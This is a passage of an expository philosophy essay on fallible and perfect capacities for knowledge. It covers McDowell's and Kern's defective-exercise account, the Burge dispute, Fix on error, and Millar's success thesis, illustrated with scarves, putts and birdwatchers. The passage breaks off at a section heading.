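# Perfect and fallible capacities for knowledge: how to explain error, in people and in learned systems

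## What a capacity for knowledge is, and what it would be for one to be perfect

A capacity for knowledge is a power whose successful exercise consists in knowing something. Sight is the standard example. People learn by looking what colour a thing is, how many chairs are in a room or whether the bus has come. Memory and calculation are capacities for knowledge too. All three can also leave a person with a false belief, and philosophers disagree about the capacity's role in such a mistake. Some think that the person exercised it badly, some that she did not exercise it at all, and some that it worked as it should and gave her a misleading appearance. An old sceptical worry lies behind the disagreement. If all our powers of knowing can end in error, perhaps none of them gives us knowledge even when nothing goes wrong.

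### Capacities and their exercises

People have capacities even when they aren't using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a glass, which is fragile while still in one piece, with a person who has the ability to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. An exercise of a capacity is a particular occasion on which someone uses it. The entry also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player still has the general ability to serve when she has no racquet, ball or court, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires them. Similarly, a person with normal colour vision in a pitch-dark room still has the general ability to tell green things by sight. The dispute about error concerns capacities in this general sense.

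"Capacity" is a safer word here than "ability". The encyclopedia reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. Speaking French is therefore an ability, but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Seeing that something is green seems more like understanding French than speaking it. Several writers on perception do use "ability" for recognising things, though their choice of word matters little.

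In *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, McDowell (2011) discusses the capacity to tell by sight whether a thing is green, and light that is unsuitable for telling colours. We can fill in the details with an example set in a shop. A shopper holds a green scarf up to the window, in daylight, and sees that it is green. Further inside, tinted lamps that she doesn't know about make blue scarves look green too. There she picks up a blue scarf and then a green one, and believes that each is green.

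Her last belief is true, but few people would say that she knows the scarf's colour, since under those lamps she would have believed the same of a blue one. She succeeded with the last scarf if her capacity is only one for believing truly, but not if it is a capacity for knowledge. In *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Miracchi (2015) holds that the competences (reliable capacities) that account for our knowledge are competences to know, and that they have to be reliable at producing knowledge, not just true belief. Ernest Sosa, the best-known defender of the rival view, starts from fallible competences to form true beliefs and treats knowledge as what manifests them. He too can deny that the shopper knows, because luck rather than competence made her belief true. The two views still differ over what counts as a failure of the capacity, and for Miracchi some true beliefs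 do.

McDowell describes success in even stronger terms. When the shopper's capacity works at the window, he says, the scarf's greenness is "visibly there" for her. This gives her a conclusive warrant, a ground for belief that she could not have if the belief were false.

### Fallibility and Kern's paradox

By McDowell's definition, a capacity is fallible if someone can exercise it without doing what it is a capacity to do. Because the definition concerns what can happen, a shopper who has never stood under a tinted lamp has as fallible a capacity as one who has. A capacity is fallible whether it fails once in a million exercises or every third time. The definition also puts no limit on how much a successful exercise can achieve, which is the point McDowell most wants to make.

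Many philosophers have thought that there is such a limit. Kern (2017), in *Sources of Knowledge*, asks how beings who are liable to error can have knowledge at all, and she puts the difficulty as a clash between two premises, which she calls the Paradox of Knowledge:

1. Perceptual knowledge must rest on experiences that guarantee the truth of the judgement, because nobody can know something false.
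2. Perceptual knowledge must rest on experiences that are compatible with the judgement's being false, because our knowing is liable to error.

To know the scarf's color at the window, the shopper seems to need an experience that a blue scarf could not have given her. But under the lamps, a blue scarf can look green to her. So it can seem that her experience guaranteed nothing even at the window and therefore, by the other premise, that she did not know.

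Longworth (2018) argues in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity* that the reason given for each premise is too weak to support it. The fact that nobody can know a falsehood shows that knowledge requires truth, but not that experience alone has to supply the guarantee. Experience might do so only in combination with other sources, or it might be part of the knowledge rather than its ground. Longworth is broadly sympathetic to the demand for a guarantee, and most of his questions concern the premise about error. Our liability to error shows at most that some of our judgements lack a guarantee, while the paradox needs all of them to lack one.

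Kern requires that whenever the shopper knows by sight that something is green, her grounds guarantee that it is. The blue scarf shows that her grounds do not guarantee the truth of every judgement she might make by sight about what is green. These two claims are consistent. To conclude that she never knows by sight what is green, one has to show that her grounds never guarantee the truth of such a judgement, and one bad judgement under a lamp does not show that. People usually move from "some of her judgements lack a guarantee" to "all of them do" because they think she could not tell the bad case from the good one, and that thought needs its own argument.

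One of two obvious ways out is to give up the demand that grounds guarantee truth. Kern calls such views "positions of moderation", and Hazlett (2017), in a review also titled *Sources of Knowledge*, counts Sosa's as their main representative in her book. Kern objects that if someone can exercise a competence in the right conditions and still miss the truth, then she reaches it only by luck when she does, and knowledge is not luck. Hazlett replies that expert shooters may hit the target nine times in ten under ideal conditions, and nobody would call the nine hits lucky. That seems right, because the shooters' skill explains the hits even though it doesn't guarantee them. So the appeal to luck does not on its own establish that knowledge needs guarantees, though Kern may have other reasons for thinking so.

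Kern and McDowell both take the other option, which is to keep the guarantee and deny that fallibility threatens it. A capacity can have bad exercises without its good exercises being any worse. McDowell develops this point against Tyler Burge, who holds that experience cannot give conclusive warrant because perception is fallible.

### Three things "perfect" can mean

"Perfect" is the natural opposite of "fallible", and writers on the subject use it, or similar words, to mean at least three things that are easy to confuse.

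A capacity might be perfect because no exercise of it can fail. We can call such a capacity unfailing, which is what "perfect" means without qualification. A capacity that has never failed is not necessarily unfailing, because it could still fail in an exercise that has not taken place. Candidates are rare. Miracchi mentions that some philosophers see one in the Cogito, Descartes's "I think", because anyone who judges that she is thinking is thinking, and so cannot be wrong. Kern imagines another, a perceiver who could not have a perceptual experience that showed things as other than they are. In the shop, a blue scarf would never look green to this perceiver, whatever the lighting.

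A capacity might instead be perfect because its possessor, if she takes care, can always tell a failed exercise from a sound one. We can call such a capacity transparent. McDowell moves from the other notion to this one within a few pages. He first explains fallibility as the possibility of exercises that fail, then writes that calling a perceptual capacity fallible means that it does not ensure that its possessor can always tell the defective exercises from the rest. He thinks a capacity that did ensure this would be "in principle infallible", even if its possessor sometimes mixed them up through carelessness.

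Being unfailing and being transparent are different properties. Suppose a meter displays the name of a colour when its owner points it at a surface. Under tinted light it often displays the wrong name, but a warning lamp comes on whenever the name is wrong and at no other time. These errors mean that the meter is not unfailing, but it is transparent, because an owner who watches the lamp can identify every error. The meter is therefore fallible by McDowell's opening explanation and perfect by his later one.

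Transparency and unfailingness are easy to confuse because, if error means false belief, both protect a careful person from error equally well. A shopper whose eyesight worked like the meter would never, if she paid attention, come to believe that a blue scarf was green, because she would notice the warning and hold back. But she would still not know the scarf's colour, and for a capacity for knowledge that is a failure. The same distinction applies to McDowell's own comparison, the capacity to sink eight-foot putts. Even the best golfers miss some, and a golfer who misses can generally see that the ball is not in the hole.

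A capacity can also be infallible without being transparent, at least if transparency includes being able to recognise a sound exercise as sound. Longworth observes that Kern's infallible perceiver may have no idea that she is infallible. All her experiences are accurate, and could not have been otherwise, but she may be unable to tell that they are accurate by reflecting on them. He compares this to the fact that water is H2O, which is a necessary truth but does not by itself entitle someone to infer "this is H2O" from "this is water".

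Lastly, a capacity might be perfect in the sense of fully developed rather than half-learnt. Kern writes that a small child is not yet "in perfect possession" of the rational capacity for knowledge because she lacks concepts that it calls for. Without the concept of a badger, for instance, she cannot explain that she knows there is a badger over there because she sees one. Bakhurst (2018), in *Trouble with Knowledge*, a critical notice of Kern's book, doubts that missing concepts can fully explain the child's case, since plenty of adults lack some concepts without having a worse capacity for knowledge. He thinks the child must lack a facility with that kind of explanation. On either reading, the contrast is between a mature capacity and an immature one. A master dyer has developed the capacity to tell green things by sight about as far as anyone can, but an unfamiliar lamp may still mislead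 her.

Kern also calls single exercises of a capacity perfect. On her account, someone knows something if and only if their belief is a "perfect exercise" of a rational capacity for knowledge. Bakhurst finds this misleading and suggests "adequate" instead, because Kern herself describes a spectrum from perfect exercises to the most varied failures, which ought to include exercises that succeed without being perfect. A perfect exercise in Kern's sense does not require a perfect capacity. The shopper's look at the scarf by the window can be a perfect exercise even though her capacity is fallible.

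### Three accounts of a mistake

On the defective-exercise account, the shopper looking at the blue scarf under the lamps exercises the same capacity that she exercised at the window, but this exercise falls short of what the capacity is for. McDowell and Kern hold this view. Kumar, in *On Andrea Kern's "The Knowledge View of Perception"*, reports a later version, in which perceptual experience simply is perceptual knowledge when the capacity operates perfectly, and can fall short of knowledge when the exercise is defective. A defective exercise need not be the shopper's fault, since the light may be to blame. Miracchi, who speaks of "degenerate exercises", adds that a failure counts as an exercise of a competence only because of its relation to the successes.

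The no-exercise account denies that she exercised the capacity to recognise green things at all. Millar argued in *What is it that Cognitive Abilities are Abilities to Do?* (2009) that to exercise an ability to recognise something by perception is already to acquire knowledge, and keeps this view in *Recognitional Abilities and Knowing What One Sees* (2024). Carter, who rejects the view in *Exercising Abilities*, illustrates that it implies that a chess player who draws fifty games in a row against Garry Kasparov has not once exercised an ability to beat him. If exercising any capacity requires succeeding, then every capacity is unfailing by definition. People are still fallible, because they can think they are exercising a capacity when they are not.

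On the misleading-appearance account, the shopper's sight worked as it should, and her mistake was to take the scarf's look at face value. Under those lamps the blue scarf sent her eyes much the same light that a green one sends by the window, and her visual system responded as a sound one does, so the scarf looked green to her. Longworth describes a related view, in which a drinker's experience of a wine guarantees that it is a Haut-Médoc Cabernet, but he judges, through inattention or lack of practice, that it is an Aconcagua Cabernet. The fault is again in the judging and not the sensing, though here the taste need not be misleading. A defender of the misleading-appearance account has to say which capacity the shopper exercised successfully. It would have to be a capacity to have things look to her as they should in the light there is. It can hardly have been the capacity to tell whether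 things are green, because she failed to tell.

The same choice arises for machines that confidently give wrong answers, such as a language model (a program that has learnt from a large body of text to produce more text) that confidently states a false date. Which description fits, if any does, depends partly on whether a machine can have a capacity for knowledge at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts even abilities to agents.

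## Error as a defective exercise of a fallible capacity

On McDowell's and Kern's account, the shopper under the tinted lamps did exercise her capacity to tell green things by sight, but defectively. McDowell worked out his version in a long dispute with the philosopher of mind Tyler Burge. Both accept that every perceptual capacity is fallible, but they disagree about what follows from that.

### From fallible capacities to inconclusive warrants

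The dispute started from a question about how much people must understand to know things by looking. McDowell follows the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that someone with this sort of knowledge can state what entitles her to her belief. Burge thinks this asks too much of ordinary people, as Black explains in *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, a review of McDowell's lecture of the same name. Suppose the shopper's experience gives her only a defeasible warrant, meaning one that she could have even if her belief were false. To defend her belief, she would then have to argue that nothing defeats her warrant on this occasion, and most people have never thought about defeating conditions. McDowell answers that she needs no such argument if she can simply see that the scarf is green. She need only be able to say something like "I can tell a green thing when I see one".

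Burge's complaint therefore depends on the claim that experience cannot give a conclusive warrant, and McDowell takes him to base that claim on fallibility. McDowell (2013), in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, quotes the passage he has in mind. With the conclusion that McDowell thinks Burge draws from it, the argument goes like this:

1. Our perceptual capacities are fallible.
2. Perceptual states are components of these capacities.
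3. So every perceptual state is subject to possible error, and this is true of each particular state as well as of each kind of state.
4. If a perceptual state is subject to possible error, someone could be in that state while the belief it supports is false.
5. So no perceptual state gives a conclusive warrant.

Step 3 is the problem because "subject to possible error" can mean several things. It might mean that other experiences of the same general sort mislead the shopper, as the one under the lamps did. Fallibility does imply that, but nothing follows from it about her experience at the window. It might also mean that her experience at the window could have gone wrong, for example if someone had fitted a tinted pane. Burge does hold, in another passage that McDowell quotes, that a perceptual event that succeeded could have failed. But a letter that has arrived is certainly there, even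 though it could have been lost in the post. To get to step 5, Burge needs a stronger reading, on which the shopper could have been in the very state she was in at the window while the scarf was blue.

McDowell holds that when a woman sees through a window that a scarf is green, its greenness is visibly there for her, and that she could not be in this state if the scarf were blue. If a tinted pane had made a blue scarf look green, she would have been in a different state, even if she couldn't have told the difference. He argues in *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* that fallibility is a property of capacities, or perhaps of the people who have them, so it does not settle what she achieved when she looked at the scarf.

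Burge denies that he argued this way and thinks McDowell accused him of a simple fallacy about entailment. McDowell says he does not know what to make of the denial. He explains that his target was a mistaken idea of what it is for a capacity to be fallible.

Conant argues in *Resolute Disjunctivism* that philosophers influenced by Descartes misapply the word "fallible". It properly describes a capacity, and means that the capacity is liable to a certain kind of defect. These philosophers apply it to every exercise of the capacity, even when nothing interferes. On their view, an exercise of sight always stops short of knowledge, and the perceiver needs something more, such as Descartes's God or an inference to the best explanation of her experiences. Conant thinks such a capacity would be cognitive "in name only". The mistake is easier to see in surgery, where nobody infers from the fallibility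 of a surgeon's skill that every operation she performs goes slightly wrong.

Black traces this inference about perception to a picture of what perceiving is. According to this picture, the scarf looks green to the shopper in both places, and she goes by the look each time. Whether the scarf is green is a further matter, and when it is, the world is doing her "a favour", in a phrase of McDowell's that Black quotes. If a look is the most that sight ever provides, and a blue scarf can provide the same look, then sight never gives conclusive warrant. Someone who accepts this picture can get from fallibility to step 5, because the picture supplies what the argument lacked.

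Conant calls the picture conjunctivism, since it treats seeing as an appearance plus a fact that matches it. McDowell's alternative is a form of disjunctivism, the view that perceiving and merely seeming to perceive differ in kind or in the warrant they give, even when the subject cannot tell them apart. Conant adds that we have to understand the good exercise of a capacity before the defective one. He calls the defective exercise "privative", meaning that we understand it as lacking something the good one has, and compares it to stage thunder. Real thunder is not stage thunder with something added, and someone with no idea of thunder could not understand what the stagehand was imitating.

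The disagreement between McDowell and Burge is narrower than this contrast suggests. Burge mainly objects that disjunctivism conflicts with the science of perception. McDowell replies that he does not deny that the good and bad cases have something in common. His disjunctivism is about what experience contributes to knowledge. He can accept psychologists' claim that the shopper's visual system did much the same thing in both places and still deny that her warrant was the same.

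McDowell's reply to the argument from fallibility therefore succeeds, but it only removes a reason to think that the shopper's warrant at the window was inconclusive. He has a separate argument that her warrant was conclusive. As Black reports, he believes people would accept that a belief can be knowledge when its warrant leaves open that it is false only if that seemed the only way for us to have perceptual knowledge. This won't persuade someone who agrees with Hazlett that a skill can explain its successes without guaranteeing them.

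### The eight-foot putt

McDowell thinks the mistake about fallibility is easier to recognise in golf. Good golfers sometimes miss eight-foot putts, but it would be absurd to infer that when one of them holes a putt, she did something less than hole it. We describe her capacity by what she does when it goes well, so even though she sometimes misses, she has a capacity to hole putts and not just to roll balls towards holes. McDowell makes the same point about basketball players and free throws in another version, which Conant quotes.

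The golf analogy refutes the general principle that a capacity to do something cannot sometimes fail, since a golfer who can sink putts sometimes misses. But a golfer who misses can see the ball on the grass, whereas the shopper finds out whether the scarf is green by looking, and her looking is what has gone wrong. McDowell accepts that even the most careful person could not recognise some defective exercises as defective at the time. He also raises the worry that a conclusive warrant is no use to someone who cannot tell that she has it. He answers that knowing something by sight includes knowing that one sees it, which is itself a substantial claim.

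The difference damages only part of the analogy. Suppose a golfer putts in thick fog, hears nothing and cannot see where the ball went. If it dropped, she holed the putt, so a success can be complete even if the person who achieved it cannot tell. But the golfer has no reason to believe that the ball is in the hole, whereas McDowell wants the shopper's success to be her reason for believing that the scarf is green. The putt does not support that part of his view.

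A conjunctivist can accept the analogy too. Suppose a golfer strikes two putts in exactly the same way, and one drops while a loose pebble turns the other aside. It is natural to say that she did the same thing both times and that only the conditions on the green differed. Holing a putt then looks like a stroke plus favourable conditions, and conjunctivists think seeing has the same structure. They can agree that she really holed the putt and that the shopper really saw the scarf's colour, and still hold that the shopper's own contribution was the same in both places. Nothing about golf rules this out, so McDowell has to rely on his view of perception to resist it.

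### Kern on favourable and unfavourable circumstances

Kern requires more of a capacity for knowledge than McDowell needs to answer Burge. According to Hazlett, she thinks that such a capacity must guarantee truth whenever someone exercises it in appropriate circumstances, a guarantee that Sosa's competences do not provide. The capacity is still fallible, because circumstances are not always appropriate. The shopper gained knowledge by exercising her capacity at the window, where circumstances were favourable, but formed a false belief when she exercised the same capacity under the lamps, where they were unfavourable.

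Knowledge and error therefore have different kinds of explanation. As Bakhurst puts Kern's idea in *Trouble with Knowledge*, when all goes well we can explain why someone knows just by saying that she exercised her capacity. She needs nothing beyond that exercise in order to know. To explain an error, we have to mention something that interfered. The shopper believes that the scarf at the window is green because she can tell green things by sight and she looked. To explain why she believes that the blue scarf is green, we also have to mention the lamps.

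One could object that the two explanations only seem different because they are incomplete. Her success depends on daylight as much as her failure depends on the tinted lamps, so complete explanations of both would mention her capacity and the light. A comparison in Fix's *The Error Condition* helps Kern here, although Fix is writing about action. We need oxygen to breathe, but it is no accident when we succeed, because our capacity to breathe is a capacity to breathe oxygen. Human colour vision is likewise a capacity to tell colours in reasonable light, so daylight is a condition the capacity requires, while a tinted lamp interferes with it.

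This reply works only if we can say which circumstances are favourable without checking whether the person got the answer right. If "favourable" just means "such that she succeeds", every capacity, however poor, guarantees success in favourable circumstances. For colour vision, we can describe favourable circumstances independently, as plenty of white light, a clear view and a moderate distance. But it is still an open question whether a person with good eyesight could go wrong in those circumstances. Hazlett's expert shooters, who miss one shot in ten under ideal conditions, are meant to be an example of people who have a capacity and still sometimes fail in favourable circumstances.

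Kern's idea that exercising the capacity is enough for knowledge also affects which exercises count as defective. Conant accepts this idea and criticises McDowell for holding only that a good exercise puts someone in a position to know. McDowell imagines a customer who is looking at a green tie but does not trust her eyes, because she wrongly believes that the light in the shop distorts colours. When she later finds out that the light was fine, she says that she was seeing the tie to be green all along. McDowell thinks that nothing was wrong with her seeing and that she merely failed to accept what it presented to her.

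Conant thinks that the customer's exercise of her capacity to see was defective. At the time, she could not have said "I see that it is green", and he holds that anyone who sees in the full sense can say so. He compares her to a sleepwalker, who can report afterwards that she was sleepwalking but cannot know it and say it while she walks. If Conant is right, an exercise can be defective without leading to a false belief about its object, since the customer believed nothing false about the tie's colour. That fits the idea that the capacity is for knowledge. McDowell could reply that her capacity to see succeeded and that her mistake was in her judgement about the light.

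### Why there is no capacity to get things wrong

One objection to this account is that a capacity at work in both knowledge and error may be as much a capacity for error as for knowledge. Someone who has never been able to see colours, for example, cannot mistake blue for green by the way it looks. The best replies come from the philosophy of action, particularly from constitutivism, the view that what a capacity is determines the standard for exercising it.

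Constitutivists must reconcile this with another widely held thought, that a standard applies only to someone who can violate it. Fix illustrates the thought by contrasting a formula for gravity with traffic law. If fruit fell faster than the formula predicts, the formula would be false and the fruit would not be at fault. But a driver who keeps to the left in America breaks American traffic law without falsifying it. Fix is answering Douglas Lavin, who raised a difficulty in "Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error" (2004). If being able to go wrong is a capacity that agents have, then the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles and partly a capacity to violate them. Being an agent would then not commit anyone to following the principles rather than violating them.

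Lavin's solution is to weaken the condition, so that a principle applies to an agent as long as some possible agent could go wrong by it. Fix argues that this does not help, because going wrong is still something an agent has a capacity to do, even if that agent is merely possible. He poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that complying with a standard and deviating from it are two activities.

Suppose that a person has one capacity to comply and another to deviate, and that one or the other governs whatever else she does. Whether she should answer 54 when she adds 36 and 18 then depends on which capacity governs. She might look for a principle that settles which one should govern, but she could comply with that principle or deviate from it, so the same question arises about it and about every further principle. The only instruction she ever reaches has the form "do A or don't do A", which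 is not a standard because nobody can disobey it.

Suppose instead that she has a single capacity, partly to comply and partly to deviate. To exercise it, she would have to do both, and her instruction would be "do A and don't do A". Nobody can obey that, so it is not a standard either. Fix compares this supposed capacity to a capacity to list the members of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. There is no such set, so there is nothing to have a capacity to do. He adds that a single capacity to comply *or* deviate fails for the same reason as the pair of separate capacities.

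Fix writes about action, but he counts hearing as a capacity in his sense, and his argument applies to knowing as well. If the shopper's capacity were a capacity to judge rightly or wrongly whether things are green, her judgement about the blue scarf would be as good an exercise of it as her judgement at the window, and she would have made no mistake. Anyone who thinks she did make a mistake has to describe her capacity in terms of getting the answer right.

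Someone with a fallible capacity can make mistakes, and we still need to say what this "can" means. Fix, who thinks that only organisms have capacities, distinguishes what people can do because they have a capacity from what can happen when they exercise it. Someone who can walk can put one foot in front of the other while keeping her balance. She can also trip, which a goldfish cannot do because it cannot walk. But tripping is something that can happen when she walks, not another thing she has learnt to do. Fix credits the same thought to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that anyone who can calculate can also miscalculate, but that the ability to calculate is a competence and the possibility of miscalculating is "not another competence but a liability". If training stopped a bookkeeper from ever miscalculating, she would not lose any ability.

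The possibility of error also depends on the possibility of success because what counts as an imperfection depends on what the capacity is for. A burp spoils a song but makes no difference to a walk. We have to know what singing is before we can say which events during a song are flaws in it, but we can understand what walking is without knowing the ways to trip. Conant claims that good exercises of perception have the same priority over defective ones. This priority is easier to accept for walking, where scepticism is not at issue.

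### Internal and external imperfections

Fix says that errors do not always come from outside, although the phrase "what can happen" might suggest that they do. An imperfection is internal if it expresses a defect in how far the person has developed the capacity, and external if it does not. If someone walking to the shop takes a false step and falls, the imperfection is internal, but if a tornado picks her up, it is external. An imperfect exercise can still succeed. A person who stumbles but reaches the shop has walked there successfully, while one who breaks a leg and gets only halfway has not.

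Internal and external imperfections can produce the same wrong answer, so we cannot always tell from the answer alone which kind was responsible. A pupil adding 36 and 18 gets 14 in the right-hand column, writes down the 4, forgets to carry the 1, and arrives at 44. If she forgot because she has not yet mastered carrying, the imperfection is internal. A practised adder doing the same sum writes down the carried 1, but a drop of water blots it out before she gets to the next column. She also arrives at 44, but in her case the imperfection is external.

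The distinction fills a gap in Kern's account of circumstances. The shopper might stand at the window in perfect daylight and carelessly take a turquoise scarf for a green one. It would be odd to call her own carelessness an unfavourable circumstance, but we can say that this mistake came from an internal imperfection and her mistake under the lamps from an external one. Her capacity would then guarantee success only if she had developed it fully and nothing outside interfered. Fix says much the same about action. People whose capacity to act is perfect, in the sense of fully developed, can still fail, but only when something outside stops them, as when an undersea eruption sends a wave over an expert's sandcastle.

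J. L. Austin, Ryle's contemporary at Oxford, would have rejected even this qualified guarantee. In a footnote that Fix quotes, Austin wrote that a human capacity is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason". He also described a soldier who hears the order "right turn" and turns left, although he is paying attention and knows his right from his left. Fix accepts that such simple mistakes happen, but he thinks a fully developed capacity would be free of them, so only bad luck could make it fail.

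Fix may not be entitled to this. When he discusses adding, he says that someone has perfectly developed the capacity if she is able to compute all sums. But a person who is able to compute every sum might still forget to carry a 1, and her slip would not show that there was some sum she was unable to do. When he discusses action, he sets a stronger requirement, that she always exercises the capacity as she should. This makes it true by definition that a fully developed capacity never slips, and Austin can accept that while saying that no human being has such a capacity. Kern's guarantee risks becoming empty in the same way if every unexplained miss counts as a sign that the shooter had more to learn. McDowell's answer to Burge is not affected, because he needs only some exercises to be fully successful and can do without a description of conditions in which all of them would be.

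The walker who stumbles and still reaches the shop also bears on Bakhurst's complaint that Kern should not require a "perfect" exercise for knowledge. In *Trouble with Knowledge*, he considers that she might reply that she only means the exercise is enough for knowledge, with no further conditions, and he grants that this idea is essential to her answer to scepticism. But he still wants room for successes that are less than perfect. The stumbling walk is one example, and there are similar ones in perception. A shopper might look at the scarf in failing light, take it for grey, turn it over, and then see that it is green. She knows its colour in the end, though she exercised her capacity clumsily. Bakhurst's word "adequate" covers this case, and Kern can adopt it without losing anything she needs.

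He also notices that Kern sometimes says that a small child cannot exercise the capacity perfectly, and sometimes that the child does not yet possess it perfectly. He suggests that for a child these may be the same. Fix's distinction between an exercise and a state of development gives a reason to keep them apart. A child who can add only small numbers has an imperfectly developed capacity, but there may be nothing wrong with how she adds 2 and 3 to get 5. The difference matters for Kern because if knowing requires a perfect exercise, and small children are incapable of one, then they know nothing. This does not follow if they merely have more to learn.

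### Which capacity did she exercise?

When Fix says that 54 is right for someone adding 36 and 18 and that 2 is right for someone dividing them, he assumes we know which operation she is performing. This assumption is a problem for the defective-exercise account when the answer is wrong. The pupil who wrote 44 did exactly what someone would do by adding each column and ignoring the carrying, and she certainly has the capacity to do that. We could then say that she exercised this weaker capacity without fault and did not exercise her capacity to add. Similarly, the shopper under the lamps has a capacity to tell how things look to her, and the scarf did look green. If we can always find a weaker capacity that the person exercised successfully, we don't need defective exercises, and Millar's denial that failures are exercises of the capacity begins to look right.

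Part of the reply is that the weaker capacity comes with the wrong standard. For someone who is adding columns without carrying, 44 is the correct answer. If that was all the pupil was doing, her working was correct and her mistake must have been elsewhere, perhaps in believing that she was adding. But the mistake seems to be in the working. If her teacher points to the missing 1, she will change the 44 to 54, and she won't protest that she was doing something different.

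We can't tell from someone's movements alone which capacity she exercised. Fix cites Ryle's example of a clown whose tumbles look like a clumsy man's but are exercises of skill. The two men differ in what they are doing, which is often settled before we know the result. A person can be walking to the shop even if she never gets there, and the expert was building a sandcastle when the wave arrived. Similarly, the pupil can have been adding 36 and 18 even though she never reached their sum. If she had simply guessed 44, she would not have been adding them. Fix accepts that people sometimes fail to exercise a capacity at all, and the guess would be an example.

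Most of what the pupil wrote down fits the weaker procedure equally well, so something else has to make it true that she was adding. Kern's account suggests an answer. In a passage that Longworth quotes, Kern says that when a person exercises a capacity for knowledge, part of that exercise is representing it as agreeing, perfectly or imperfectly, with the capacity. The pupil takes herself to be looking for the sum of two numbers, which guides what she does at each step and explains why she treats the missing 1 as a mistake. This seems to be the best reply available to the objection, because it connects the failed exercise with the right standard without requiring the exercise to meet it.

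The reply applies only to subjects who have some idea of what they are trying to do. Longworth is not convinced that every subject with a capacity for knowledge must have a conception of its success, and Hazlett objects that Kern's requirements exclude the knowledge of animals and children. A dog that follows a scent to the wrong tree seems to have made a mistake in tracking, though it has no concept of knowledge. In the dog's case, a defender would have to appeal to something else, such as the fact that the same training explains both its successes and its failures.

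The reply is also more convincing for adding than for seeing. Adding takes time and has steps, so someone can go wrong partway through. Ryle, as Conant reports, distinguished between "observe" as a verb for hunting and as a verb for finding. One can hunt without success, but a mistaken finding is a contradiction. A shopper who carries a scarf to the light and turns it over is hunting for its colour, and we can easily say that she was doing this and failed. But people often see a thing's colour at a glance, without having looked for anything. If the glance misleads someone, there was no activity already under way that we could identify as the exercise that went wrong. The defender then has only the person's impression that she was seeing the colour, which she could have even if she was not exercising the capacity.

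## Whether a mistake is an exercise of the capacity at all

A birdwatcher has learnt to recognise goldfinches by sight. Most mornings one comes to her feeder, and she knows at a glance what it is. One day at dusk a siskin comes instead, another small finch with yellow on its wings, and she takes it for a goldfinch. McDowell and Kern would say that she exercised her ability to recognise goldfinches both times, though defectively at dusk. Alan Millar thinks she did not exercise it at dusk. Ernest Sosa and Susanna Schellenberg agree with McDowell that one capacity is at work in success and failure, but neither describes it as he does.

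### Millar's success thesis

Millar holds that someone exercises an ability only if she does what it is an ability to do, and that an ability to recognise goldfinches by sight is an ability to know from the way they look that they are goldfinches. So the birdwatcher exercised her ability in the morning. At dusk she formed a belief in what seemed to her the same way, but she did not exercise the ability, because there was no goldfinch to recognise.

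In recognition of this kind, the look of a thing prompts the judgement directly, without a prior belief about how the thing looks (Byrne 2021, reviewing Millar's 2019 book *Knowing By Perceiving*). Recognition also depends on the surroundings. Suppose someone has mixed bars of soap that look exactly like lemons in with real lemons. A cook who picks up a real lemon and believes it is a lemon is right, but she has not recognised it. In an ordinary kitchen she would have recognised it, without needing to know that there was no such soap around. If she did need to know that, she would have to recognise other things first, and the same requirement would apply to each of them.

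If the success thesis is true, no ability is fallible in McDowell's sense, since nobody can exercise an ability and fail. Millar therefore has to locate our fallibility elsewhere, most naturally in our judgements. A person who can recognise goldfinches can also judge that a bird is a goldfinch without recognising it as one, and she may not notice the difference.

However, she cannot do this too often. Another review of the book, Phillips's *Knowing by Perceiving*, reports that for Millar a person has an ability only if she is reliably successful. One of Millar's examples is an apprentice gardener who correctly judges that a flower is a rose but could just as easily have called a peony a rose. The apprentice did not recognise the rose, because he lacked the general ability to do so. Reliability therefore determines whether someone has an ability, and success determines whether she has exercised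 it on a given occasion. Storrs-Fox's *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (2023) describes abilities as more or less fallible depending on how liable they are to fail. Millar can accept these degrees, but he has to measure them by how often a person tries but fails to exercise her ability.

Difficult feats are a problem for the view that abilities must be reliable. Roger Federer was able to serve aces, although most of his serves were not aces. Millar (2016), in *Abilities, Competences, and Fallibility*, discusses the similar case of throwing a dart into the narrow ring worth 25 points. He answers that these are success-rate abilities, which are abilities to do something at a certain rate. He had already applied the idea to a person who can make a basket from ten metres about one time in ten. She exercises this ability over a series of throws in which roughly a tenth go in, and no single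 basket is an exercise of it.

Carter objects that the baseball player Ted Williams, who batted .344 over 7,706 times at bat, would then have exercised his famous ability only seven times. Carter gets seven by counting one exercise for every thousand times at bat. Counting by a smaller number would give more, since 43 hits in 125 is the same average, and Millar asks only for a rough rate. Still, it is hard to deny that Williams exercised his ability to hit a baseball each time he hit one.

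Millar denies that abilities to recognise things are success-rate abilities. He has to, because otherwise the birdwatcher's mistake could be part of an exercise of the ability, just as a missed dart throw can be part of a series with the right success rate. But some identifications are as hard as hitting a target at darts. Suppose an expert names distant wading birds through haze and is right nine times in ten. Millar could say that she never knows which bird she is looking at, which seems harsh. Or he could say that she has a narrower ability, which she exercises only when she can see enough of the bird. That is more plausible, but we would need a way to say how much is enough without first checking which answers were right.

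### The quarrel with McDowell

Millar and McDowell both think that someone who sees a goldfinch is better placed to know about it than someone who merely seems to see one. They disagree about whether a capacity for knowledge can be exercised defectively.

The success thesis suggests an objection to McDowell. He describes the birdwatcher's capacity as a capacity to tell a goldfinch when she sees one, and at dusk she failed to do so. If she still exercised the capacity, exercising it must be something she did both at dusk and in the morning, such as judging from the bird's look. Her knowledge in the morning then starts to look like that judgement plus favourable conditions, which is the conjunctivist picture McDowell wants to avoid. Millar avoids it more simply, because he holds that she exercised her ability only in the morning.

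McDowell could follow Conant and answer that we understand a defective exercise only through the good one, so the two need not share an ingredient that we could specify separately. The objection shows that McDowell needs this claim about priority, but not that the claim is false.

Millar also rejects the idea that seeing a bird and hallucinating one must be different kinds of experience. He thinks the same experience could occur in both, but the person would be responding to a bird only when seeing one. Phillips doubts that this fits common sense, because what makes the difference between knowing and not knowing would then lie outside the person's conscious perspective. McDowell, by contrast, wants the presence of the thing the person sees to be part of that perspective.

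### Exercising one ability by doing something else

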